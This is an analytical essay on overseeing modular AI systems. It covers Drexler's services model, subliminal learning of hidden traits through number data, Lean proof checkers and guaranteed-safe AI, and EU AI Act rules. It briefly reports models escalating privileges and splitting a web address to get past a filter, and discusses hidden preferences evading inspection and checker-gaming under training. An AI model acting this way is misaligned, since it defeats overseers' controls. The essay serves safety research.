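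Memory also lets information build up over time. Drexler points out that digital systems can separate performing a task from learning. An airport could freeze the planner's weights and erase its working notes after each landing sequence, so that a message on Monday could not affect a plan on Thursday. But the arrival system's trained components keep learning from a shared memory, so they have this protection only if engineers control when they learn and from what.

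The first limit is much less useful for today's language models, because their training leaves out so little general knowledge. A model trained on a large part of the public internet has learned how airports work, how people respond to flattery and how attackers break into common software. The limit still applies to private and recent facts. The language model cannot use the radar system's password or an aircraft's present position unless it guesses them correctly or is given them. Overseers can therefore still withhold the facts that a component would need to cause some kinds of harm.

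### Abilities outside the task

Drexler also expects components to reliably lack abilities far from their tasks. A vision system won't prove theorems, for example, and a translation program won't steer vehicles. Competing systems have to deliver results quickly and cheaply, so optimisation tends to remove capacity for anything else. He therefore expects optimised components to have no spare capacity for thinking about world domination.

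This is a fair description of the arrival-time predictor. Training on past flights would not have taught it to write a persuasive message to a controller.

It describes translation today poorly, because people now get translations from the same language models that write software and plan journeys. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023), Matthew Barnett says Drexler's report gave him the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy. He thinks it neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many jobs.

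Economic pressure can favour a general model because its developer spreads the cost of training over many customers. Suppose an airport could train a narrow model to read directives for $500,000, or rent a general model for $20,000 a year. Renting would take 25 years to cost as much, and the general model would come with many abilities the airport hadn't asked for.

Drexler claims only that a component under strong pressure for efficiency will not devote substantial resources to unknown activities that are irrelevant to its objectives. Harmful activities may use few resources, or they may help with the task. For example, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview ran code with higher privileges to make edits that its assignment needed. Rewarding a model for finishing such assignments could encourage hacking instead of removing it.

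Drexler also proposes shaping what a component can do by giving it an efficient outside resource during training, which leaves little pressure for it to develop the same ability internally. For example, the planner might train alongside a program that calculates the turbulence behind each aircraft. It would then probably rely on that program, which engineers could test separately, and they could see every use. This works best when the component starts without the ability, because a language model that can already do arithmetic doesn't lose that ability when given a calculator.

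So the premise that a component lacks certain abilities holds mainly for components trained from the start on one narrow job. The airport therefore has a reason to keep the small predictor, even if a general model could estimate arrival times just as well.

### What the calls reveal

Different jobs require different services, so a record of the services a system uses gives clues to what it is doing. Drexler calls this a kind of "mind reading". A system that organises food production would normally use services for preparing and delivering food. If it started using services for synthesising nerve poisons, someone should investigate.

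In the arrival system, an overseer can see that requests for the wind, the runway status and the weight of each aircraft fit the job of planning landings, while requests for the controllers' shift rota or the event log's settings don't. The overseer can do this without knowing how the planner represents any of this information.

General models weaken this evidence. If a model can do a subtask internally, it makes no tool call, so the log has no record of the subtask. If it has a general-purpose tool, such as permission to run any code it writes, the log may contain the same entry, "ran code", for a weather calculation and for an attack on the radar server. Engineers can restore much of the information by offering only narrow tools, such as one that returns the wind at a named runway, but this makes the system less flexible, and somebody has to add a tool for each new need.

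The premise that access is restricted holds up better than the others when a component is general, because it doesn't depend on what the component knows or can do. If the planner has a read-only connection to the radar, it can't alter the radar data through that connection. But the restriction is only as good as the computer security that enforces it. Claude Mythos 5 tried to get past a filter by splitting a web address into pieces, which the arrival-time predictor could never do. A restriction that easily contains a narrow component may therefore fail to contain a general one.

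Components can also exchange messages that nobody can read, such as lists of 200 unlabelled numbers. Drexler suggests training another network to extract a particular kind of information from them. For example, the messages contain each aircraft's position if the second network can recover it, and probably don't if it can't. He limits this suggestion to representations that are opaque but "not adversarially opaque", meaning that nothing has shaped them to prevent this extraction.

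The suggestion has some support under that restriction. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models before and after further training on a narrow subject. The differences in activations on the first few tokens of random text revealed what the training had been about. Steering the model with those differences produced text resembling the training material. However, narrow training probably leaves an unusually strong trace, so this result doesn't show that a failed search means the information is absent.

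### A preference hidden in numbers

Overseers might expect plain numbers or ordinary text to be easier to check because they can read them. Cloud and colleagues tested this in experiments on what they call subliminal learning. According to Hughes's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, they released the work in 2025 and *Nature* published it in 2026.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the basic design:

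1. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love owls.
2. They ask it to continue sequences of numbers. For example, after 192, 437, 362, 144, 711 it might write 654, 823, 571, 298, 436.
3. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They train a student, which starts as a copy of the same base model, on the remaining replies without the instruction about owls.
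5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds 'Subliminal Learning' Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits* reports that student models named owls more than 60% of the time, compared with about 12% otherwise. Traits also passed through computer code and simple mathematical reasoning. Hughes reports that students could pick up violent tendencies from data with no references to violence.

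A toy model with two weights, *u* and *v*, shows how this can happen. Suppose it answers number prompts with *u* + *v*, and *v* alone sets its preference for owls. Both weights start at 0. Researchers train the teacher to prefer owls by raising *v* to 1, so it now answers number prompts with 1. They then train the student, which also starts with both weights at 0, to give the same answer. Because *u* and *v* affect the answer equally, training raises them equally until both reach 0.5. The student has now acquired half of the teacher's preference for owls from numbers alone. If the preference had depended on a third weight that didn't affect the number answers, the student would have acquired none of it.

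Cloud and colleagues proved more generally that, under suitable conditions, when a teacher and student start with the same weights, learning from the teacher's outputs moves the student in the teacher's direction. But Cloud said in IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* that researchers did not know exactly how the effect works in language models. Later papers disagree about the mechanism.

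A shared starting point helps a great deal but is not essential. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained students on numbers from teachers given a preference for a particular animal, and compared them with control students trained on numbers from models without the added preference. The table shows how many students favoured the animal more than every control did, and the median increase in the animal's probability among those students.

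| How teacher and student compare | Students above every control | Median increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

In every row, such students were much more common than expected by chance, but most of these models had only 160 million weights, and the effects between unrelated models were usually small.

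Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only the frequency of each number. In three small models, this preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer, so an inspector could detect some of the signal by counting how often each number appears, but only with a suitable set of numbers for comparison. In four larger models, it preserved 5% to 36%.

Other researchers have questioned how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained one student under its usual opening instruction, and it mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers. When they removed that instruction, the rate fell to 13%, close to the 9% before training. The effect also vanished when they trained all the model's weights instead of using LoRA, a method that needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and learns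 a compressed correction to them. For a 4,000 by 4,000 table of weights, a full correction contains 16 million numbers, while the smallest LoRA correction, of rank 1, contains 8,000, in two lists of 4,000.

That fragility offers limited reassurance, because LoRA is a common way to adapt models. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 sequences from a teacher model that favored cats. The student whose weights all changed named cats 3% of the time, while the one with a rank-1 LoRA correction named them 87% of the time. Nief and colleagues had claimed that the effect peaks at a middling rank, but Feng and colleagues found that it weakened steadily as the rank rose when they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank. More data strengthened the effect, and with enough data it appeared even in students whose weights all changed.

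The effect also occurs with other kinds of data. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that a teacher can pass on a bias through faithful paraphrases of text that contradicts the bias. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that preferences for animals and faces can pass through an unrelated task with pictures of numbers. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary questions, and a second model removes any answer that hints at the preference. The remaining answers can influence even unrelated models. But Feng and colleagues report that careful human and AI readers can often find subtle traces of the preference in these answers.

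*Covert Influence Between Language Models* distinguishes the meaning a person can read in a text from an influence on other models that nobody can infer from that meaning. Filtering replies by format does little to stop this influence, because a reply of ten numbers of up to three digits can still carry about 100 bits, and 10,000 such replies can carry about a million.

### What subliminal learning means for Drexler's argument

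The experiments are consistent with Drexler's claim about boundaries, since the students received only a preference that the teacher already had. But they undermine the idea that an overseer can find out what crosses a boundary by reading it. His exclusion of adversarial opacity doesn't solve this problem, because nothing in the original experiment was trying to hide the preference.

They also concern training rather than ordinary communication. If the planner's weights are frozen, a list of numbers from the language model can't give it a new preference in this way. The danger in the arrival system comes from its memory. Suppose the planner tends to leave too little space behind heavy jets. Engineers might delete every plan with too small a gap from the memory, then train a new copy of the planner on the rest. The copy could still acquire the tendency, even though an inspector would approve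 every remaining plan.

The airport could reduce this risk by recording which model wrote each entry and training only on radar tracks and the controllers' own decisions. This restricts what enters the training data without requiring anyone to interpret the entries. However, if a controller accepts most of the planner's proposals, the controller's decisions would still carry some of the planner's influence into training.

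Engineers could also train a test student on the memory and question it, which is similar to Drexler's suggestion of using one network to extract information from another's messages. They would need to vary their questions, because a direct question might miss what the student had learned. Feng and colleagues found that many students, when asked for their favourite animal in one word, answered "Qwen", the name of the model, but mentioned the teacher's animal when answering everyday questions.

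In all of these experiments, researchers chose and planted the traits. According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues consider the traits' simplicity a limitation and recommend more rigorous safety tests, such as monitoring models' internal mechanisms. Their recommendation therefore gives some support to those who want to look inside components.

### Rival planners and critics

Drexler has since proposed ways to arrange components so that overseers don't have to trust each one as much. His essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* models these arrangements on human institutions. No one understands everything about a mission to the Moon, but spacecraft get there because teams propose plans, managers choose among them, other teams carry out limited tasks, and reviewers look for problems.

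An AI system could divide its work in the same way. Several models would compete to propose plans, and others would compete to find faults in them. People would choose a plan, and specialised components would carry it out with fixed budgets and limited authority. Drexler writes that trustworthiness then emerges from structure, "not from guarantees that every component be reliable".

At the airport, planners from three companies might each propose a landing order, and two critics might search the proposals for dangerous gaps. The controller would then choose one of the proposals. The component that sends instructions to pilots could change speeds only within set limits and could not change the order.

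A system built from opaque components fails if the components collude against its purpose. Drexler thinks collusion is unlikely when the components have opposed roles, different training and limited communication. Different training is especially important because copies of one model make the same mistakes, and hidden preferences pass most easily between them.

One participant in the comments on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* suggests some practical safeguards:

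- **Short sessions.** Divide the work into small tasks and erase a model's inputs after each one.
- **Sparse messages.** Pass on only what the next step needs, in a fixed format, so that there is little room for hidden content.
- **Unrelated checkers.** Have a model from a different developer check the work.
- **Outside control.** Let carefully tested, human-written code take over when an input is unlike anything in the training data.

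The commenter would train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and rebuilds it, on the same data as the planner to recognise unfamiliar inputs. If the autoencoder rebuilds the current traffic badly, the traffic is probably unfamiliar, and a simpler program should take control. Nobody has to understand the planner for this to work. But the autoencoder is itself learned, and it may miss some unfamiliar inputs because it rebuilds them well.

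### Whether separate services can compete

Drexler's critics mostly accept that a divided system would be easier to oversee, but they doubt that people will keep building such systems. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified system.

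Ngo thinks many complex tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he kept changing it as he wrote. He can't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. Many tasks also draw on the same abilities, which makes it efficient to combine them in one system.

He accepts that advanced AI may have modules, but he expects it to be uncompetitive to require people to specify, or even understand, what each module does and how it communicates with the others. Without that requirement, the word "service" loses its meaning, since each lobe of the human brain would count as a service.

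Suppose engineers train the predictor and the planner together and let them exchange 200 unlabelled numbers instead of arrival times. The airport might then land one more aircraft an hour, but controllers could no longer check the predictor's messages against when aircraft actually land. A regulator could prevent this by requiring readable arrival times, so Ngo's argument is weaker where someone can enforce the boundary between components. It is still a strong reason to expect these boundaries to disappear where companies compete without such a rule.

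Ngo also worries about the component that combines the services. To divide up large jobs and monitor long plans, it needs a broad understanding of the world. If it pursues goals of its own, it can use all the other services to achieve them. In many current systems, a general language model has this role, so much of the important reasoning happens inside one opaque component. Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide this component into bounded services too, which again raises the question of whether the result could compete.

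Keeping humans in control may also become expensive. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI system's advice, Ngo expects companies to remove the executive and let the system act. He reports that Drexler agrees doing so would be dangerous.

### Whether AI products are becoming more modular

The evidence on this is thin. Drexler writes in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that multi-component systems have become dominant. He cites a 2024 Berkeley AI Research article, according to which the best results increasingly come from such systems. His series *AI Prospects* also describes being a generalist as one more specialised role.

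A commenter in the 2023 discussion of Barnett's post saw the opposite trend, arguing that the field could have developed the modular economy Drexler described but had produced three big laboratories with three big models. All the copies of such a model have the same memories and mostly the same values. Barnett agreed that GPT-4 was very general and not very modular, but replied that people also have general abilities and still divide their labour, so general models might come to specialise too. Neither measured how modular AI products were.

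Both could be right, because a product can gain components while relying on fewer models. Suppose the airport rents one general model and gives it three sets of instructions, so that one copy reads the directives, another plans the landings and a third criticises the plan. A diagram of the system would show three components. The airport could still give each copy its own permissions, erase its notes and log its calls. But because the copies would have the same knowledge and abilities, the critic would be likely to miss the planner's mistakes. If the airport later trained one copy on another's output, hidden preferences could also pass between them most easily. An overseer therefore needs to know which model is behind each component as well as how the components are connected.

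## Requiring understanding only of the parts that carry the safety argument

A middle position between explaining every component and relying on the boundaries between opaque ones is to decide for each component, based on the system's safety case, whether it must be understood. If the safety case depends on how a component works, somebody has to understand that component. A component can stay opaque if the safety case depends only on its output and something reliable checks each output before the system uses it.

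In the arrival system, this gives a different answer for different parts:

| Part | What the safety argument assumes | Must somebody understand it? |
|---|---|---|
| Separation checker | It blocks every plan that breaks the minimum distance | Yes |
| Radar feed and connections | The checker gets true positions, and no plan reaches a pilot without passing it | Yes |
| Sequence planner | Apparently nothing, because the checker tests every plan | No |
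| Arrival-time predictor | Nothing, if the checker takes positions from radar | No |
| Language model | Nothing, if a controller compares its settings with the day's directive | No |

If the checker took its positions from the predictor, somebody would have to understand the predictor too.

### A proof that nobody can read

Mathematics provides the clearest example of a product we can check without understanding what produced it. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the basic rules of logic. One such rule allows a step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". A program can test whether a step obeys this rule by comparing symbols, with no information about why the author took it.

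Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. Every proof has to pass Lean's kernel, a small checking program. If the kernel is sound, a proof that passes is valid, however unreliable its author. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) puts the minimum size of a proof checker at a few hundred lines of human-written code.

AI has made formal proofs much faster to produce. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and runs to some 500,000 lines. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude formalised the theorem in 11 days, largely by itself, producing 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

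On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. He had made it with Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that it came without a human-readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading one at 50 pages a day would take almost 14 years.

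The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. Their joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), gives four grounds:

- Experts had carefully vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem in the code is exactly Mathlib's statement.
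- Several checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out the easy cheat of adding the desired result as an axiom. One of the independent checkers processed the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

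Torres mentions another proof of the hypothesis that appeared on the same day, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo wrote for humans to read. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. Mathematicians therefore had little reason to rely on Masullo's proof, even though they could read it, and good reason to rely on the other proof, which they couldn't read.

This is strong evidence against the claim that people must never rely on what an opaque procedure produces. Understanding still has value. As Torres points out, the checks do not explain the proof, and mathematicians want to use its ideas on other problems.

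### When the checker is wrong

Everything now depends on the checker, so its bugs matter. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. The disproof was invalid, but Lean's official kernel accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), traces the mistake to a missing check on one kind of definition.

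The bug could be reached only by sending a definition straight to the kernel, bypassing the front end that would have rejected it. Some people suggested closing that route. De Moura replied that "soundness cannot depend on an untrusted component refusing to build a bad term." The same applies at the airport, where the separation checker has to be right even about plans that no sensible planner would propose.

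Lean's developers fixed the bug. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura describes a later safeguard, a checker called con-leche that Claude wrote and proved consistent under the close supervision of the developer Joachim Breitner. The official kernel checked that proof, which shows that con-leche can never accept a contradiction if the set theory behind it is consistent. The software that runs con-leche could still have bugs, so the developers made a second version, con-ron, in another programming language. The same bug is very unlikely to exist in both. Both versions accepted the Riemann proof.

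A language model also wrote one of the checkers, and mathematicians can rely on it for the same reason they rely on the proof.

### Whether the statement is the one people meant

A checker establishes that a proof proves a certain formal statement. People still have to decide whether that statement says what they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives this version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

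for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ

The statement is false, even though it looks right and Lean compiles it without an error. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

A statement that is too weak is more dangerous than a false one, which does limited harm because nobody can prove it. For example, someone could easily prove that the arrival system keeps all aircraft with negative altitudes apart, since there are no such aircraft, and a hurried reader might notice only that the system had a checked proof of separation.

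People can make this kind of mistake even when nobody means to mislead them. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model, many of them with Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with code and finds that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but many readers would assume that "checked in Lean" covers the paper's main theorem.

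Reading the statement can also be a lot of work. The company Axiom announced a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. To understand what it proved, someone has to read roughly 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the hardest definitions, and thinks by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system could prove it. The proof is evidence because a garbled definition would often make the theorem false, but it would not reveal a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove.

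A checked proof may also differ from the written argument that accompanies it. *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the proof in ordinary mathematical language. A Lean proof can still establish its theorem in such a case, but someone who studies the written version to learn why the theorem holds may be studying an argument that no machine has checked. The written version is in effect an explanation with low faithfulness, like Claude's story about carrying the 1.

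### Proofs about software

Engineers can use the same method on programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that, in a project with the company Theorem, Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, 2026). The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running programs on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs.

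EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) specifies that each of 239 test programs exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code to catch mistakes). This holds for every input under 64 MB, in a mathematical model of a RISC-V computer running Linux.

There are more than 10 to the power of 150 million such inputs, and the proofs cover them all. A billion tests without a crash would cover almost none of them, and an attacker would look for one the testers had missed. Along the way, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

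But the property is narrow. A library that decodes photographs could turn every picture upside down and still satisfy it. The guarantee does not cover other processors, larger inputs, or uses of a library that the 239 programs do not exercise. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a software verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions.

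In a 1995 passage that MIRI quotes, Bowen and Hinchey advise that "system development should be as formal as possible, but not more formal." They had observed that successful projects usually apply formal methods only to the critical parts. Even in CICS, a large IBM system often cited as a major application of these methods, engineers had formalised only about a tenth of the system.

They stopped there partly because of time and money, and AI is making both less of an obstacle. But engineers still can't prove that a component does its job unless they can define that job formally. They can state the minimum separation in one line, but nobody has formally defined what it means to read a directive as its author meant it, so a controller still has to check the language model's settings.

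### Checkers for systems that act

Airliners already carry a run-time checker, their collision-avoidance system. It tracks the radio signals of nearby aircraft and, if two get dangerously close, tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. It has no information about why the controller put them there, so it works the same way whether the controller is a person or a neural network.

Such a checker helps only if its output takes priority over conflicting instructions. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, one aircraft's collision-avoidance system issued a command to climb while a controller told the crew to descend. The crew followed the controller, and their plane collided with another whose own system had issued a command to descend. The collision killed 71 people.

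Unlike a proof checker, a run-time checker also needs a safe fallback for when it rejects an action. A mathematician can wait for another proof, but an aircraft can't stop in the air while its planner tries again. The safety argument therefore depends on how the fallback works.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe this arrangement for self-driving cars. During the drive, monitors test whether the designers' assumptions about the road, the weather and the car still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over that follows a smaller set of core safety rules and assumes less about its surroundings. At the airport, a short handwritten program could send aircraft to holding patterns at separate altitudes. Engineers would have to understand both that program and the checker, and know how long the aircraft could hold before running low on fuel.

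### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* extends the idea to AI in general. Dalrymple and colleagues want high-stakes systems to come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which they would build from three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't

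People should be able to audit the parts that carry the safety argument. The policy, the learned procedure that chooses actions, can remain uninterpretable. Even the safety proof can be unreadable, since people need to understand only the simple program that checks it.

The world model is necessary because most harm lies in outcomes. Engineers can check that the planner never orders a speed below 140 knots by looking at its output alone, but to check that no two aircraft will come within three miles of each other, they need a model of how aircraft respond to orders.

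They also need to model the pilots, whom nobody can predict exactly. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model should allow a range of human behaviour and that the proof should cover all of it. Suppose a pilot may take up to 30 seconds to obey an order to slow down, and the aircraft is gaining on the one ahead at 60 knots. The gap can shrink by half a mile before the pilot acts. If the verifier adds half a mile to the required distance, the plan is safe for every pilot within the range, and nobody has to know how quickly a particular pilot will respond.

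An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can take the model's own uncertainty into account. If the model goes wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a proof that covers *n* steps should hold in the real world with probability at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ

This answer is honest, but the guarantee can be weak. If the model has a one-in-10,000 chance of going wrong at each step, a proof covering 1,000 steps gives only about 90% confidence that it never goes wrong.

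Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system could be a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that accurate models of the world are possible. This argument is less convincing, because the predictions behind such plans might exist only inside an opaque network, and the proposal requires a model that people can audit. They acknowledge that there may be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in models of human behaviour.

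Their best reply is that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so a reviewer can see the figure of 30 seconds and dispute it. Still, real-world trials need fewer such assumptions, because real pilots respond at their real speeds whether or not anyone has modelled them. An airport would benefit from using both trials and proofs, since a proof covers many more situations than trials do, but only in a simplified world.

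Writing the specification may be even harder than modelling the world. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it. Engineers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network. The safety argument would then depend on the network's internals, so the middle position would require somebody to understand them.

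The proposal is more promising when people can define safety for the system as a whole. For example, engineers can formally define a collision, even though nobody can formally define what it means to correctly recognise a pedestrian in a camera image. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest simpler early targets, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

### How much a checker reduces the risk

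When a checker is imperfect, the risk that remains is

P(a bad plan gets through) = P(the planner is wrong) × P(the checker misses it | the planner is wrong)

Suppose the planner is wrong once in 100 plans and the checker misses one wrong plan in 1,000. An airport that makes 100,000 plans a year would then expect 1,000 wrong plans, and would expect the checker to miss one of them.

The second probability is harder to estimate because it depends on which wrong plans this planner actually makes. Engineers might arrive at "one in 1,000" by taking good plans, moving aircraft at random until the plans are unsafe, and counting how many the checker misses, but the planner's mistakes aren't random. If they tend to be of a kind that the checker misses one time in ten, the airport gets one bad plan in 1,000, or 100 a year.

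A partial overlap is enough to do damage. If a tenth of the planner's mistakes fall in the weak area and the rest are ordinary, the checker misses

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109

or about one wrong plan in 92. About 11 bad plans a year then get through instead of one.

Dalrymple and colleagues state that failure rates can simply be multiplied only if the failures are independent. Independence is hard to guarantee when something is searching for outputs that will pass. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture passed both Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, a checker written by a different author in a different language. The two programs had unrelated bugs, but the proof passed both because the official kernel never inspected one of its expressions and the old nanoda accepted that expression. Two checkers that each accept very few false proofs therefore give less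 protection than their failure rates suggest when a producer can search for false proofs that both accept.

In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not yet having seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being asked to. But training can have a similar effect even when the agent isn't trying to exploit anything. If the planner is rewarded for every plan that passes the separation checker, training favours any plan that passes, including unsafe plans the checker misses. Engineers can reduce this pressure by keeping the checker's verdicts out of the training data.

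They could also measure how often the checker misses the planner's own mistakes. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 1,000, the checker would have to catch about 3,000 of the planner's wrong plans without missing any. If one plan in 100 is wrong, that means running about 300,000 plans, and somebody would need a way to recognise the wrong ones without relying on the checker.

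This calculation changes what the middle position requires people to understand about the planner. They don't have to know how its weights produce a landing order, but they need some idea of when it goes wrong and whether the checker is weak in the same conditions. They can get that from trials, the log of blocked plans, or a partial explanation like the one about the roadside grass.

Suppose the planner tends to leave only the legal minimum distance behind a heavy jet on calm days, when turbulence lingers and the following aircraft needs more room. The separation checker tests only the distance, so it passes all these plans. If they make up a tenth of the planner's mistakes, at least one plan in 1,000 is unsafe and gets through, however well the checker enforces its rule. The engineers could easily add aircraft weight and wind to the rule, but they first have to find out that the planner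 makes this mistake.

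## Where laws and industry standards place the requirement

Lawmakers require that certain people understand specific things. For example, an operator may need to know what an output means, while a rejected applicant needs to know why the decision went against her. Lawmakers have mostly avoided requiring anyone to explain how a network's weights produce its behaviour.

The broadest rules are in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing (Annex III) and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I). Four articles directly concern who must understand what: *Article 13* covers what a system's maker (the "provider") tells the organisation that uses it (the "deployer"), *Article 14* human oversight, *Article 53* general-purpose models,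 and *Article 86* people affected by a decision.

| Article | Who must understand | What they must understand | What counts as proof | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | The deployer | The system's output | Instructions for use | December 2027 (Annex III) or August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 14 | The people who oversee the system | Its abilities, its limits and its output | A design and interface that make oversight effective | The same dates |
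| 53 | Regulators, and companies that build the model into a system | The model's training, testing, abilities and limits | Technical documentation | August 2025 |
| 86 | A person affected by a decision | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | An explanation from the deployer | August 2026, on its wording |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed Articles 13 and 14 by at least a year because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Once the articles apply, a type of system already on the market will remain exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

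The amendment did not postpone the right to an explanation in Article 86. But that right covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the article that defines these systems takes effect in December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

### Understanding an output without understanding the model

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must give the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, and foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks. They must also describe features that help explain an output, but only "where applicable", so a system without such features can still comply.

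Suppose a bank uses a system that rates loan applicants from 1 to 10. The bank might learn from the instructions that 8% of applicants rated 7 defaulted during testing, and that nobody tested the system on people under 21. The bank could then interpret a 7, and tell when not to rely on it, without knowing how the network produced it. This is close to what NIST calls interpretability, which concerns what a result means for the user.

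Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its "relevant capacities and limitations", notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. This is based on the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. An explanation feature may not help with over-reliance, given the experiments in which explanations led people to accept more right answers but not to reject more wrong ones.

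The Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to describe the model's training, testing and evaluation results to the EU's AI Office on request, and Annex XI adds its architecture and number of parameters. Companies that build the model into their own products must receive enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) summarises the rule. These disclosures reveal more about the model, but they don't make what it has learned any easier to interpret.

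Providers still have little guidance on how much is enough. A company that follows a harmonised standard, a technical standard the EU has officially recognised, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had by then published only one for high-risk systems, on quality management. The Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. It points providers of those models to a code of practice, which does not bring the same presumption.

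### Reasons for a single decision

Article 86 gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most uses listed in Annex III but not safety components in products, so an airline passenger could not use it to ask why her flight landed last. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a European consumer organisation, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

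The article does not define a meaningful explanation, but the EU's Court of Justice has answered a similar question about data protection. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this gives them a right to an explanation. The Court held that it does in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided in February 2025.

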